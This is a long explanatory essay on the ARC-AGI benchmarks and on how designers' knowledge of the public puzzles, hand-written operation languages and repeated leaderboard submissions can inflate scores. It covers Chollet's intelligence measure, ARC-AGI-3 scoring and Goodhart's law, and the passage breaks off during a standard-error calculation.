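# Benchmark-specific engineering on ARC: whether high scores show the solver's intelligence or its designers'

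## What ARC measures and why the designers' knowledge matters

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) is a series of puzzle tests for artificial intelligence. François Chollet introduced the first version in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). The ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded with Mike Knoop, now maintains the tests under the name ARC-AGI and runs yearly competitions on them. Chollet designed ARC to measure how well a system handles a problem that nobody prepared it for, whereas most AI tests measure how well a system does something its makers trained it to do.

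People solve most ARC puzzles without practice, but programs long failed at them. The winning entry in the first public competition, in 2020, solved only about 20% of the hidden puzzles. Scores have risen a great deal since then, but critics argue that developers often studied the public puzzles, worked out what kinds of rule come up, and built that knowledge into their systems. If so, a score reflects the work of both the solver and its designers, and the score alone does not show how much each contributed.

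### An ARC task

An ARC task consists of a few pairs of grids, typically two to five, and at least one more input grid. In each pair, an unstated rule turns the input grid into the output grid. The test-taker must find the rule and draw the missing output. Each cell has one of ten colours, and grids range from a single cell to 30 by 30.

In a made-up task, each grid is three cells by three with a black background. In the first pair, the input has a blue cell in the top left corner and the output has it in the bottom left corner. Several rules fit this pair. The grid might flip top to bottom, the cell might move down two places, or the cell might fall to the bottom row. In the second pair, the input has a red cell in the centre and the output has it in the middle of the bottom row. Flipping the grid would have left the red cell where it was, and moving it down two places would have pushed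 it off the grid, so of the three rules only falling fits both pairs. The test input has a yellow cell in the top right corner and a blue cell at the left end of the middle row. Both fall, so the answer is two black rows above a bottom row of blue, black and yellow.

Real tasks are bigger (the median grid in the original set is 9 cells high and 10 wide), and their rules are usually less obvious. The test-taker must also decide how large the output grid should be. An answer counts only if every cell is right. Chollet originally allowed three attempts at each test grid; the competitions now allow two.

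To solve the falling-cell task, a solver must know that a coloured cell remains the same object when it moves and that an edge can stop it. Chollet took a list of such basic notions from Core Knowledge, a theory in developmental psychology about what people know at birth or soon after. The list covers objects and how they touch and persist, agents with goals, small numbers, and elementary geometry. ARC tasks assume only these notions, so they contain no words, no arrows and few quantities above ten.

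Designers may therefore build Core Knowledge into a solver, and Chollet recommends that they do. A system's prior knowledge, or "priors", is what it knows before it meets a task, whether from its design or from earlier training. Chollet's rule was that systems with more extensive priors than the test assumes should not take it. The competitions have worked differently. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports that the organizers of the 2024 contest limited hardware, running time and internet access, and that the winning team trained its system extensively on altered copies of ARC puzzles.

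### Three versions and their task sets

ARC-AGI-1, the 2019 version, has 1,000 tasks, which the organizers had divided into four sets by 2024. Anyone can study the 400 public training tasks and the 400 public evaluation tasks, which are harder. Another 100 tasks are semi-private. The organizers have never published them, but they send them to commercial AI models over the internet for testing, so the tasks could leak. The last 100 are private. Entrants submit a program, which runs on a machine without an internet connection, and they learn only the score.

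Hidden tasks prevent developers from solving the puzzles by hand and storing the answers, but developers can still learn from the public tasks what sort of puzzle to expect. Comparing a system's public and private scores is an unreliable way to detect this on ARC-AGI-1. The public evaluation tasks have generally turned out easier than the private ones, so a lower private score may reflect only harder puzzles.

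ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, fixed this. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) report in *ARC-AGI-2* that they tested tasks on 407 people and kept only those that at least two people had solved. They then divided the tasks among the public evaluation, semi-private and private sets so that average human accuracy differed by no more than one percentage point between sets. The tasks keep the same format but combine more rules. In one, the test-taker must crop the picture to a framed area, rescale the coloured objects, and fit each into a hole of the same shape.

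In *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues (2026) surveyed 82 approaches and found that every family of methods scored two to three times lower on ARC-AGI-2 than on ARC-AGI-1. Some of the earlier scores probably came from preparation for the earlier puzzles. But ARC-AGI-2 is also harder for people, who take minutes on a typical task, compared with about 30 seconds on ARC-AGI-1. The survey's figures can't show how much of the drop comes from the loss of that preparation and how much from the harder puzzles.

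ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the static puzzles with small turn-based games. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid in 16 colours and can use some or all of five keys, an undo button and a click on a chosen cell (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026). Nobody tells the player what the keys do or what counts as winning. AI models are told little more than that they are playing a game and should win. Each game has at least six levels; the first serves as a tutorial, and later ones combine what the player has learned. The Core Knowledge limit still applies, so the games avoid letters, digits, pictures of familiar things and conventions such as green for "go". There are 25 public games, 55 semi-private and 55 private. The designers made the hidden games differ from the public ones so that studying the public set would help less.

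### How ARC-AGI-3 turns actions into a score

On the first two versions, a score is the share of tasks solved. ARC-AGI-3 uses Relative Human Action Efficiency (RHAE), which also depends on how many moves the solver needed. ARC-AGI-3 scores therefore can't be compared with scores on the earlier versions, as the technology news site The Decoder warned.

The human side of the comparison comes from about ten members of the public per game, all playing it for the first time. For each level, the organizers rank the people who finished it by how few actions they took, and use the upper median as the baseline: third place if four people finished, and also third place if five did. Call that number h, and let a be the number of actions the AI took. *ARC-AGI-3* gives the level score as

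S = min(1.15, h / a)²

and a level that the AI does not finish scores zero. Squaring makes waste expensive. An AI that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many would get 1%.

Later levels count for more, since the weight of each level is its number. For a game with n levels, of which the AI finishes the first k, the game score is the smaller of two quantities:

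E = min[ (1 + 2 + … + k) / (1 + 2 + … + n), (1·S₁ + 2·S₂ + … + n·Sₙ) / (1 + 2 + … + n) ]

The first quantity is a ceiling, so a very efficient start cannot make up for unfinished levels. The total score is the average of E over all games.

Suppose a game had two levels, with baselines of 10 and 30 actions, and an AI finished the levels in 8 and 60. On level 1 the ratio is 10/8 = 1.25, which the cap reduces to 1.15, and 1.15² is about 1.32. On level 2 the ratio is 30/60 = 0.5, which gives 0.25 when squared. The weighted average is (1 × 1.32 + 2 × 0.25) / 3, or about 61%. The AI finished both levels, so the ceiling is 100% and doesn't lower the score. If it had failed level 2, the average would have been 1.32 / 3, or 44%, but the ceiling would have reduced that to 1/3, or 33%.

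The official texts are slightly inconsistent. The formula squares the capped ratio, so a level can score up to 132%, but ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*, like the prose around the formula, gives the maximum as 115%. With a 115% maximum, the AI in the example would score 55% instead of 61%. The difference arises only where an AI beats the human baseline.

The organizers have also changed the rule once. Originally, the baseline was the second-best human player and the cap was 100%. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the old baseline let one lucky run set the standard, and that a single weak level could pull down the score of an otherwise excellent game. Together, the two changes raised scores by about half a percentage point.

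RHAE counts only moves that affect the game as actions, so reasoning, note-taking and running code do not add to the count. This matters for deciding who deserves the credit for a score, because software that lets a model record its observations, or test a plan in a simulation before moving, can raise the score without using extra actions, and someone has to design that software.

### Why skill alone does not show intelligence

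Chollet built ARC on the argument that what a good performance proves depends on how the performer acquired the skill. When a person plays chess well, an observer can infer a good deal about that person's mind, because the player must have learned the game, and the ability to learn chess is useful for learning other things. The inference fails for a machine that got its skill in some other way. When IBM built Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, its engineers learned how to make a chess program but very little about thinking in general. Chollet argues that people who see intelligence in such a program confuse a process with its product. The engineers' thinking was the intelligent process, and the chess program was its product.

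The same goes for puzzles. If an engineer solves an IQ test item and writes the solution as a program, then in Chollet's words "the only intelligence at work here is the engineer's". Thomas Evans did this in the 1960s with ANALOGY, a program that solved geometric analogy problems of the kind found in intelligence tests.

Chollet argues that designers can also give a system skill through training data, without writing the answer in by hand. He illustrates this with a deliberately crude machine, a lookup table that stores situations with good responses and meets any new situation with the response for the most similar stored one. Given enough data, such a table can play any video game well, though it has almost no ability to handle anything unlike what it has stored. Chollet thought the leading systems of 2019 were closer to this table than their publicity suggested. OpenAI Five had learned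 Dota 2 from 45,000 years' worth of play and beaten top professionals, yet within days of its public release, players below champion level had found reliable ways to defeat it.

So a high score on a known task is weak evidence of intelligence unless we also know how much prior knowledge and training went into it. ARC Prize applies this to its own tests. Its *ARC-AGI Series* states that if a system has task-specific knowledge that people lack, its score becomes "a measure of the developer's cleverness in encoding that knowledge".

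One can accept the argument and still think there is more to intelligence than learning efficiency. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary in dialogue form, doubts that the two are the same but grants that efficient learning is one manifestation of intelligence. Chollet did not present his definition as the only correct one either.

### System-centric and developer-aware generalization

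Generalization is, roughly, success in situations that differ from earlier ones. Chollet distinguishes two kinds, depending on whether the developer's earlier situations count as well as the system's. System-centric generalization is a system's ability to handle situations it has not met itself. Machine-learning researchers usually measure this kind when they train on one set of examples and test on another. Developer-aware generalization is the ability to handle situations that neither the system nor its developer has met, which amounts to treating the developer as part of the system.

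If a programmer sees a task in the public set where "coloured cells fall to the floor", they can write that rule into a program. When the program solves its first falling-cell puzzle, it generalizes in the system-centric sense, because it has never run on any task before, but it hardly generalizes in the developer-aware sense, because the programmer had already seen the rule.

The developer of a hand-written solver has never seen ARC's private tasks, so each one the program solves is, taken literally, new to both of them. A solver that does well on the private set has therefore shown some developer-aware generalization, but how much depends on how far the private tasks differ from the ones the developer studied. Chollet acknowledged in 2019 that ARC offers no measure of this difference, and that conceptual overlap between tasks might allow shortcuts. The public competitions were held partly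 to find out whether such shortcuts existed.

### The measure in symbols

Chollet's formula turns the yes-or-no question into a matter of degree. It uses algorithmic complexity, H(x), which is the length of the shortest program that produces x. H(x | y) is the length of the shortest program that produces x when given y as input. For a given task, let Sol be the shortest program that solves it well enough, and let IS₀ be the system before it sees the task. The formula uses three quantities, each a proportion of H(Sol).

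The system's priors, P, are the part of the solution that the system already contains:

P = [H(Sol) − H(Sol | IS₀)] / H(Sol)

A system's experience, E, is the relevant new information it receives while learning the task, summed over all steps and divided by H(Sol). On ARC, this information comes from the example pairs.

The developer-aware generalization difficulty, GD, is the part of the solution still missing when one has both the system and Train, the shortest program that handles the examples perfectly:

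GD = H(Sol | Train, IS₀) / H(Sol)

The intelligence of the system over a range of tasks is then

I = average over tasks of [ ω · θ · Σ p(C) · GD / (P + E) ]

Here θ is the level of skill that counts as solving the task, and ω is the value the person measuring puts on it. The sum runs over every course of training C that leads the system to a solution, weighting each by its probability p(C). The most important part is the fraction GD / (P + E), which measures how far the system had to go beyond what it was given, relative to how much it was given.

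Suppose two solvers, A and B, solve the same 40 of 100 hidden tasks. A's designers studied the public tasks for months and wrote operations such as "let every object fall" and "complete the symmetrical pattern". B's designers supplied only objects, directions and a way to repeat a step. Both solve the falling-cell task. Suppose its shortest solution is 100 bits long, A already contained 60 of those bits and B 20, and the examples gave each another 20. The remaining bits were 20 for A and 60 for B. If Train holds exactly the information in the examples (a simplification), those remainders, as fractions of the 100 bits, are the generalization difficulty. A's fraction is 0.2 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.25, and B's is 0.6 / (0.2 + 0.2) = 1.5. The two solvers have the same leaderboard score, but on this task B scores six times as high as A by Chollet's measure.

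These numbers are invented. Nobody could replace them with real ones, because there is no general procedure for computing H, and Chollet concedes that fully quantifying a system's prior knowledge would be impractical. In the 2019 paper, he recommends comparing only systems with similar priors. ARC leaderboards report a score and a cost but not P, so readers have to judge P for themselves.

Chollet also distinguishes built-in knowledge about the task, which counts against a system, from built-in ways of learning, which do not because they are what the test is trying to measure. He grants that the border between the two is partly subjective. A network designed to treat the grid as a two-dimensional surface has an advantage on ARC, and one could describe that design as either knowledge about the puzzles or a better way of learning from pictures.

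### Goodhart's law

Knowledge about ARC gets into ARC solvers largely because people want high ARC scores. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once somebody uses it as a means of control. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure" (quoted in El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024, *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*). *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as what happens when optimization causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. On ARC, the goal is the ability to handle unfamiliar problems, and the proxy is the score. The paper distinguishes four mechanisms, each of which could operate on ARC.

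Regressional Goodhart can occur even when everyone behaves well. If the proxy equals the goal plus some noise, selecting the highest proxy values also selects favourable noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates this with a basketball team that recruits on height alone. Height is an imperfect guide to ability, so the tallest candidates will on average be less exceptional in ability than in height. For ARC, the noise includes luck on a small test. A system that has an even chance of solving each of 100 independent tasks will often score five points or more above or below its true level. The top entry among thousands therefore probably owes its score to both ability and luck.

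In extremal Goodhart, optimization pushes a system into a region where the usual relationship between a measure and what it stands for no longer holds. People who do well on ARC-like puzzles also tend to do well on other mental tasks, which is partly why Chollet expected a good ARC solver to be useful elsewhere. But none of those people had practised on hundreds of thousands of artificial ARC puzzles. A model that has is far outside the range in which anyone observed the connection.

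Causal Goodhart arises when an intervention changes how the proxy and the goal are related. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who trains pupils in test-taking. The pupils' scores on two different tests may both rise, but each score now predicts the other less well. Similarly, a developer who adds a "let every object fall" operation raises the ARC score without improving general ability. In the extreme case, the developer sets the score directly. The ARC Prize Foundation demonstrated this by publishing a program that replays recorded human moves and gets 100% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games.

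Adversarial Goodhart involves a second party with its own aims. In a well-known (possibly invented) example, the British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. ARC's organizers want progress on general intelligence, but they offer money and prestige for scores, with a grand prize of $600,000 in 2024. The mechanism doesn't require bad faith from entrants, because the contest rewards a team for spending five months on whatever raises its score.

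The causal and adversarial mechanisms fit the complaint about designers' knowledge most closely, because both involve someone acting on the score. The other two affect how much to trust a winning entry and models trained on many similar puzzles. El-Mhamdi and Hoang distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which further optimizing the measure is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. The complaint about ARC depends only on the weak form, in which the score rises but the ability to handle unfamiliar problems does not change.

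### Where designers can put their knowledge

A developer who has learned something about ARC puzzles can build it into a system in at least six places.

- The language. Many solvers search for a program that turns each input grid into its output. Their designers often write a domain-specific language (DSL) for the purpose, a small programming language whose built-in operations, or primitives, suit ARC. If "let every object fall" is a primitive, the example task takes one step.
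- The prompts, for systems that ask a language model to propose solutions. Ryan Greenblatt's 2024 entry had the model GPT-4o write thousands of Python programs for each task, and Chollet and colleagues note that this approach takes a lot of prompt engineering to work well.
- The architecture of a neural network, for instance a way of encoding positions that tells the network which cells lie above and beside each other.
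- The training data. Developers turn, mirror and recolour the public puzzles, and they generate new ones; one collection that entrants could use in 2024 added 400,000. With large commercial models, outsiders often cannot tell how much ARC-like material went in. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, use the term "knowledge-dependent overfitting" for gains that rest on this kind of coverage.
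- The harness, which is the software around a model that decides what it sees, what it remembers, which tools it has and when it gets called. A harness for ARC-AGI-3 might contain a strategy for exploring an unknown game, which its author worked out by playing the public ones.
- The choice of which version to submit. A team may build fifty variants, score them all and enter the best. Nobody has written a fact about ARC into the winner, but the choice itself carries information from the test into the system, and inspecting the code would not reveal it.

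## Hand-written transformation languages: the 2020 Kaggle winner and its successors

In the spring of 2020, the data-science website Kaggle hosted the first public ARC competition, a three-month contest with 914 teams. Johan Sokrates Wind, who competed under the name icecuber, won it with a program that solved about 21% of the 100 private tasks. The program used no machine learning. Wind had written a small language of grid operations, and for each task the program searched for a sequence of operations that turned every example input into its output.

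The division of labour between designer and program is easier to see here than in most later systems. Wind chose the operations, and the program selected which to apply to each task and in what order.

### How Wind chose the operations

Xu, Khalil and Sanner (2022), in *Graphs, Constraints, and Search for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus*, report that Wind developed his language by first solving 200 ARC tasks by hand. According to *Formal Fields* (2020), a paper on automatic programming that summarizes what the top competitors wrote on Kaggle, he also guessed what ideas the hidden tasks might contain and added those to the language.

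Wind looked at 200 puzzles, guessed what else their author might think of, and wrote operations for it. Whenever a guess was right, Wind rather than the program had generalized from the seen tasks to the unseen one.

Bober-Irizar and Banerjee (2024), in *Neural networks for abstraction and reasoning*, count 42 functions in the finished language, and 142 variants in all, because some functions come in several versions (the one that erases a colour has a version for each of the ten colours). Each takes a grid and returns a grid. Some rotate, reflect, crop or recolour the grid, or fill in the interior of objects. Others split the picture into connected objects or pick out the object with the most coloured cells. Bober-Irizar and Banerjee adapted a number of Wind's operations for their own language, including two more peculiar ones, one that gives every black cell the colour of its nearest coloured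 neighbour and one that deletes each row or column that repeats an earlier one.

ARC allows every test-taker to know about objects and reflections. Deleting repeated rows is a harder case. A person needs only Core Knowledge to understand the operation but has to think of it during the task, whereas Wind wrote it into the program beforehand.

### From input to output

A short chain of such operations can solve this made-up task. Dots are black cells, and the letters stand for blue, red, yellow and grey. The first column shows the first example's input, and the last column shows its output. The two columns between them show intermediate steps, which the solver has to discover.

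```
input      erase grey   crop    flip left-right
. . . g    . . . .      b .     . b
. b . .    . b . .      b b     b b
. b b .    . b b .
g . . .    . . . .
```

The second example has a larger shape.

```
input        erase grey    crop     flip left-right
. r r r .    . r r r .     r r r    r r r
. r . . .    . r . . .     r . .    . . r
. . . g .    . . . . .
```

The program starts without the information that grey cells are clutter or that the shape needs flipping. It applies each of its operations to all the example inputs and the test input at once, and stores each resulting set of grids. It then applies the operations again to the stored grids, in chains of up to four. If any variant could follow any other, there would be about 409 million chains to try.

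Many of those chains produce the same result. Erasing grey and then flipping gives the same grids as flipping and then erasing grey, and two half-turns give back the original. The program keeps only one copy of each distinct result, in a directed acyclic graph (a network of steps that never loops back on itself). Bober-Irizar and Banerjee put the size of this graph at up to ten million entries, which an ordinary computer can handle.

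After three steps, the program reaches an entry whose example grids match both outputs. Turning the cropped shape a quarter-turn anticlockwise would also have worked for the blue shape, but it would have made the red one three cells high and two wide, so the second example rules it out. The test input has been through the same operations:

```
test input   erase grey   crop    answer
g . . .      . . . .      . y     y .
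. . y .      . . y .      y y     y y
. y y .      . y y .      . y     y .
. . y g      . . y .
```

Several chains may fit the examples but give different outputs for the test. The program ranks them with a rule of thumb that favours simpler ones and submits the top three. Before searching, it standardizes the colours and guesses the size of the output grid. It also augments the examples by flipping them along the diagonal and swapping their colours.

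The program finds the answer by searching, but the search contributes little information. Picking one chain of three transformations from 142 variants takes about 21 bits, less than a computer normally uses to store three letters of text. Wind wrote the code that finds the edges of a shape and crops the grid to them, and that code is much longer than 21 bits. In the terms of Chollet's formula, most of the solution was already in the system before it received the task.

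### When an operation is missing

Suppose Wind had left all the reflections out of his language. The red shape is an L and the output is its mirror image. No sequence of rotations can make an L into its mirror image, so no chain of transformations would fit, however long the program searched.

It would then fall back on what Bober-Irizar and Banerjee call the greedy stacker. This takes some of the examples, searches the stored grids for those that best match the still unexplained parts of the output, and layers them, treating black as transparent. Stacking can solve tasks that no single chain can, such as those whose output shows a shape and its reflection. But the grids all come from the same 142 variants, so stacking can't add an operation that none of them performs.

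Wind had to limit the number of operations because each one he added made the search larger. With 200 variants instead of 142, there would be about four times as many four-step chains. He also allowed only operations that take a single grid, because a language that combined grids freely would have had far too many possible programs to search. A designer who can include only a limited number of operations has to pick the ones that ARC tasks are likely to need, which is why studying the public tasks helps so much.

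Wind's program failed on some tasks that people find simple, including two of the three that Xu and colleagues show. In the first of the three, grey objects turn red if they have six cells and blue otherwise. In the second, red columns slide upward until they hit a blue object. In the third, single cells grow towards a green object until they touch it.

Xu and colleagues built a solver called ARGA that groups cells into objects and then searches for operations on them. Its language has four basic ways of selecting objects and 11 of changing them, such as "move until it collides with something". On 160 tasks about objects, ARGA solved 57 and Wind's program solved 64. This is an impressive result for such a small language, but ARGA's designers had chosen the tasks to suit a solver that works with objects, and had developed the language on some of them.

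The comparison also showed a weakness in Wind's approach. Among the tasks that involved moving or extending objects, his program found a formula that fitted all the examples on 56, but its top-ranked test answer was right on only 36. So on at least 20 tasks, it had a formula that fitted the examples but gave the wrong answer. When a program tries hundreds of millions of combinations against three or four examples, some will fit by luck. ARGA's figures for the same tasks were 38 and 34.

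*MADIL* (2025) gives a rough indication of how much Wind's study of the puzzles helped. It presents a solver that looks for the most compact description of a task's grids. The solver's designers used only the public training tasks and never looked at the public evaluation tasks. MADIL solved 59 of the 400 evaluation tasks, and Wind's program solved 117. I would not attribute the whole difference to preparation, since the two programs also search in different ways.

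Xu and colleagues don't say how Wind's 200 tasks were split between the two public sets, so some of the 117 may also be puzzles he had already solved by hand.

Weights & Biases' *Thoughts on the ARC benchmark* complains that the Kaggle contest produced no major new solutions, "just a lot of engineering to incorporate priors and do fast program search". *The ARC Benchmark* applies Chollet's own measure of intelligence, arguing that each extra operation adds prior knowledge, so a solver that needs more operations to reach the same score is less intelligent. Wind himself wrote after winning, "Unfortunately, I don't feel like my solution itself brings us closer to AGI".

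That may be a little too modest. No two ARC tasks have the same rule, so nobody could have written the rules of the private tasks into a program in advance. Wind's result showed that one can write down the parts in advance, and that for about a fifth of the tasks a fast search will then put them together. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) credits these early solvers with showing that part of ARC was tractable at all. (The 2020 entries pooled together reached 49%.)

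### Programs that extend their own language

An obvious remedy is to let the program invent its own operations. DreamCoder, a system Kevin Ellis and colleagues introduced in 2020, does this in alternating phases. It searches for programs that solve tasks, adds useful pieces of those programs to its language, and trains a neural network to guide the next search.

Bober-Irizar and Banerjee adapted DreamCoder to ARC. Their version solved more than three times as many tasks as an earlier attempt with the same system, but far fewer than Wind's program. People had done much of the work before the solver ran. Bober-Irizar and Banerjee sorted ARC tasks by the concepts they involve, which they considered vital to designing a good language, and then wrote the starting operations, taking some from Wind. The solver's score therefore also reflects his study of the puzzles.

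### Hodel's solvers

Michael Hodel's language, arc-dsl, is an extreme case of hand-coding. He wanted it to be able to express a solution to any ARC task with a small set of operations, each useful for many tasks, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Domain Specific Language for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC-DSL-LLM)*, a catalogue entry for an adapted version. He wrote solver programs for the public training tasks to show that the language worked.

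For the made-up task above, such a solver would erase grey, crop and flip in three lines. Wind's program has to find those steps, whereas in Hodel's case a person understood the puzzle and typed them in. Santilli notes in *arc dsl* that the repository seems to contain only the language and the manual solutions, with no search.

One could easily turn the collection into a "solver" that scores very high on the public training set. The program would run each of the 400 stored solutions on a task's examples, keep the one that fits, and apply it to the test input. It would only have to select the right solution, which takes fewer than nine bits of information. In Chollet's formula, the generalization difficulty would be close to zero, and so would the measured intelligence. The program would have no solution for a private task with a new rule.

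Hodel never presented his solvers as an intelligent system. Others have found them useful because they clearly record a person's understanding. ARC Prize directs newcomers to one of his notebooks as an example of searching with a hand-written transformation language. In *Capturing Sparks of Abstraction for the ARC Challenge*, Andrews (2024) gave a language model complete solutions written in a more readable version of Hodel's language and asked it to comment the code, break it into reusable chunks, and describe both the steps and the general tactics behind them. Andrews started from solutions because even commercial models struggled to understand many tasks from the grids alone. Any system that builds on the model's explanations relies partly on Hodel's work, even if it contains none of his code.

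### ConceptARC: new tasks about familiar concepts

A solver can get a task right without having the concept the task is about. If it answers one counting puzzle correctly, it may be able to count, or some other operation may happen to give the same grid. Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell (2023), in *The ConceptARC Benchmark*, tried to distinguish these two cases by testing each concept many times.

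They chose 16 concepts, such as "copy", "inside and outside" and "extend to boundary", and wrote ten new tasks for each. Every task has three test inputs, for a total of 480. They made the tasks easier than the original ARC so failures would be more informative. They then ran Wind's program and the runner-up from the 2020 contest, which used a genetic algorithm to search for sequences of 50 hand-written operations. For comparison, they recruited people online and analysed the answers of 415 of them, after excluding those who failed very simple tasks or gave nonsensical explanations. People and programs had three attempts at each test input.

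People averaged 91% across the concepts, Wind's program 51%, and the runner-up 28%. The table shows the concepts on which Wind's program did best and worst.

| Concept | People | Wind's program | Runner-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extend to boundary | 93% | 77% | 47% |
| Filled and not filled | 96% | 73% | 43% |
| Above and below | 90% | 70% | 33% |
| Move to boundary | 91% | 37% | 30% |
| Order | 83% | 27% | 23% |
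| Copy | 94% | 23% | 27% |

The program's uneven scores across concepts are more informative than its average. People find extending a line to the edge of the grid about as easy as moving an object to the edge, whereas Wind's program did twice as well at extending as at moving. The individual figures are rough because each concept had only ten tasks, but one would expect this pattern from a solver whose abilities depend on which operations its author happened to write.

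People and Wind's program also made different kinds of mistakes. In one task, the solver had to copy a green and red object into a blue rectangle. One person made the copy correctly but deleted the original, which still shows a grasp of the idea. Moskvichev and colleagues saw no sign of the notion of copying in the program's answer. This may simply be because copying an object to a marked place involves both an object and a destination, while Wind's operations take only one grid at a time.

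Moskvichev and colleagues conclude that the programs lack the abstractions ARC is meant to test. That seems right, but Wind's program still scored 51% on tasks that other people wrote three years later, so its operations clearly carried over to puzzles he had never seen. The new puzzles were fairly close to the old ones, though, since each of the 16 concepts is central to at least one public ARC task. A few also had shortcuts, such as a test where copying the input gives the right answer. And because the new tasks are easier by design, the rise from 21% to 51% is not evidence that the program generalizes better than the contest suggested.

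The results also show that programs with similar scores on one test can differ widely on another. The top two programs in the contest scored 21% and 19%, but on ConceptARC the winner was 23 points ahead. GPT-4, a general language model that OpenAI had not designed for such puzzles, averaged only 19% there when given the grids as rows of numbers, so in 2023 hand-written operations still had a clear advantage.

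### AlexNot: a symbolic solver in 2026

Moskvichev and colleagues doubted that this kind of search would ever come close to human performance, even with many more operations. The makers of ARC-AGI-2 then removed or redesigned tasks that brute-force search could solve. Nicky Case and Nora Danger still built a solver without any neural network for the new version, partly to find out how far one could get. They call it AlexNot in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026).

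AlexNot searches for the program that best compresses the examples. It penalizes each candidate program for its length and for the errors it leaves, so a short program that gets most cells right can beat a long one that gets them all right. This lets the search improve on near misses, which a search that accepts only exact matches can't use. AlexNot uses an evolutionary search, which repeatedly varies promising programs and keeps the better ones. It produces a range of possible answers, weighted by plausibility.

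The designers' knowledge of grids enters mainly through the pattern-matchers, hand-written heuristics based on Core Knowledge that steer the search towards promising programs. Case and Danger compare the matchers to intuition, since someone who looks at two grids often notices straight away that an object has moved and never considers most other possibilities.

A person supplied the knowledge in both the operations that determined what Wind's program could express and the pattern-matchers that influence where AlexNot looks first. Case and Danger can fairly reply that ARC permits Core Knowledge, but that standard is loose. One designer could write a general matcher for movement, another could write matchers for the particular movements that keep appearing in ARC puzzles, and both could claim to follow it. Performance on hidden tasks is a better guide than a designer's claim to use Core Knowledge.

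AlexNot's own score of 13.33% comes from the public evaluation set, whose tasks were not hidden. Case and Danger describe it as on par with the top three private-set scores of 2025, which ARC Prize lists as 24.0%, 16.5% and 12.6%. AlexNot is therefore level with third place and well below first. Its score amounts to 16 of 120 tasks. One fewer would have put it below third place, and four more would have put it above second. Its cost is more remarkable, at $0.000035 per task compared with $0.20 for the 2025 winners.

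The evidence from hidden tasks comes from Case and Danger's test of AlexNot combined with NVARC, the neural system that won in 2025. The combined system scored 31.53% on the Kaggle leaderboard, compared with NVARC's prize-winning score of 24.0%. If the two scores are comparable, AlexNot solved hidden tasks that NVARC missed, so its pattern-matchers work on more than the public puzzles. But the 24.0% is a private-set score, and some of the gap could come from differences in the tasks used for the two scores.

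Case and Danger also address the suspicion that AlexNot is only good at ARC. They built a second version, AlexNot-ODE, which recovers differential equations from data. A differential equation describes how something changes over time, such as how a cup of coffee cools faster the hotter it is compared with the room. Given a few noisy measurements, AlexNot-ODE rediscovered known equations from physics, the life sciences and business.

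This is a good reply to the charge that the method is just a collection of ARC tricks, since it can find both grid transformations and equations. Chollet's framework doesn't count a general way of learning against a system. It is a weaker reply to the complaint about designers' knowledge. Recognizing that an object has moved across a grid doesn't help find an equation for cooling coffee, so somebody presumably had to supply new building blocks for the new problem. The equations were also already known, which makes it easier to choose suitable building blocks. The compression and the search carried over, but a critic of AlexNot's ARC score would be more worried about the pattern-matchers.

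## How reusing the same 100 hidden tasks can inflate scores

Wind never saw the private tasks in the 2020 contest, but he and the other entrants could see their programs' scores on them. The ARCathon contests of 2022 and 2023 and ARC Prize 2024 reused the same 100 tasks, while the prize money grew from $20,000 to $1.1 million. In their report on the 2024 contest, Chollet and colleagues estimate that entrants had received about 10,000 scores on these tasks by then. The true number may be higher, since the 2025 contest drew 15,154 entries, which Chollet and colleagues describe as similar to the year before.

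Each score gave an entrant a little information about the hidden tasks. A developer who has adjusted a program a hundred times in response to scores has to some extent prepared for those tasks without seeing them. This is meta-overfitting, in which the developer's choices come to fit one set of test tasks.

### How a score leaks information

A score on 100 tasks can take only one or two hundred values, so it carries at most eight bits of information. That is far too little to describe a puzzle, but it can be enough to choose between two versions of a program.

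Suppose a team's solver gets 20 of the 100 hidden tasks right. The team adds a "let every object fall" operation, and the score rises to 21. The team keeps the operation and now has reason to think that at least one hidden task involves falling. Next, it changes its rule for choosing among programs that fit the examples. The score drops to 19, so the team undoes the change and tries a different rule, which brings the score to 23. This last rule may really be better, or it may just happen to pick the right answer on two more of these 100 tasks. The team keeps the rule without knowing which is true.

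Small gains of this kind add up. Suppose each change to a program has a one in four chance of gaining a task, a one in four chance of losing one, and otherwise no effect, so that the changes make no difference on average. A team that tries 20 of them and keeps only those that raise the score will end up about five points higher, but its program would do no better than before on fresh tasks.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an extreme version that needs no skill. In a contest with yes-or-no answers, an entrant submits many random answer sheets, keeps those that got at least half the answers right, and combines them by majority vote. With 100 questions and 50 random sheets, the roughly 25 sheets the entrant keeps average about 54 right answers each, and their majority vote gets about 65. Blum and Hardt simulated the attack on 12,000 random answers, of which 4,000 counted towards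 the leaderboard. The combined sheet's score climbed well above one half on those 4,000 but stayed at about one half on the other 8,000.

This exact method wouldn't work on ARC. Random answers get about half of yes-or-no questions right, but they would almost never solve an ARC task, because even a three-by-three grid in ten colours can be filled in a billion ways. ARC entrants also submit a program without seeing the test inputs. Information about the hidden tasks can leak only through the developer's decisions about what to keep, which makes the leak slower and harder to detect.

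### The best of many entries

Scores can also be too high when nobody adjusts anything. Suppose a program has a 20% chance of solving each of 100 tasks. Its score will average 20%, with a standard error (the typical size of the chance deviation) of

√(0.2 × 0.8 / 100) = 0.04

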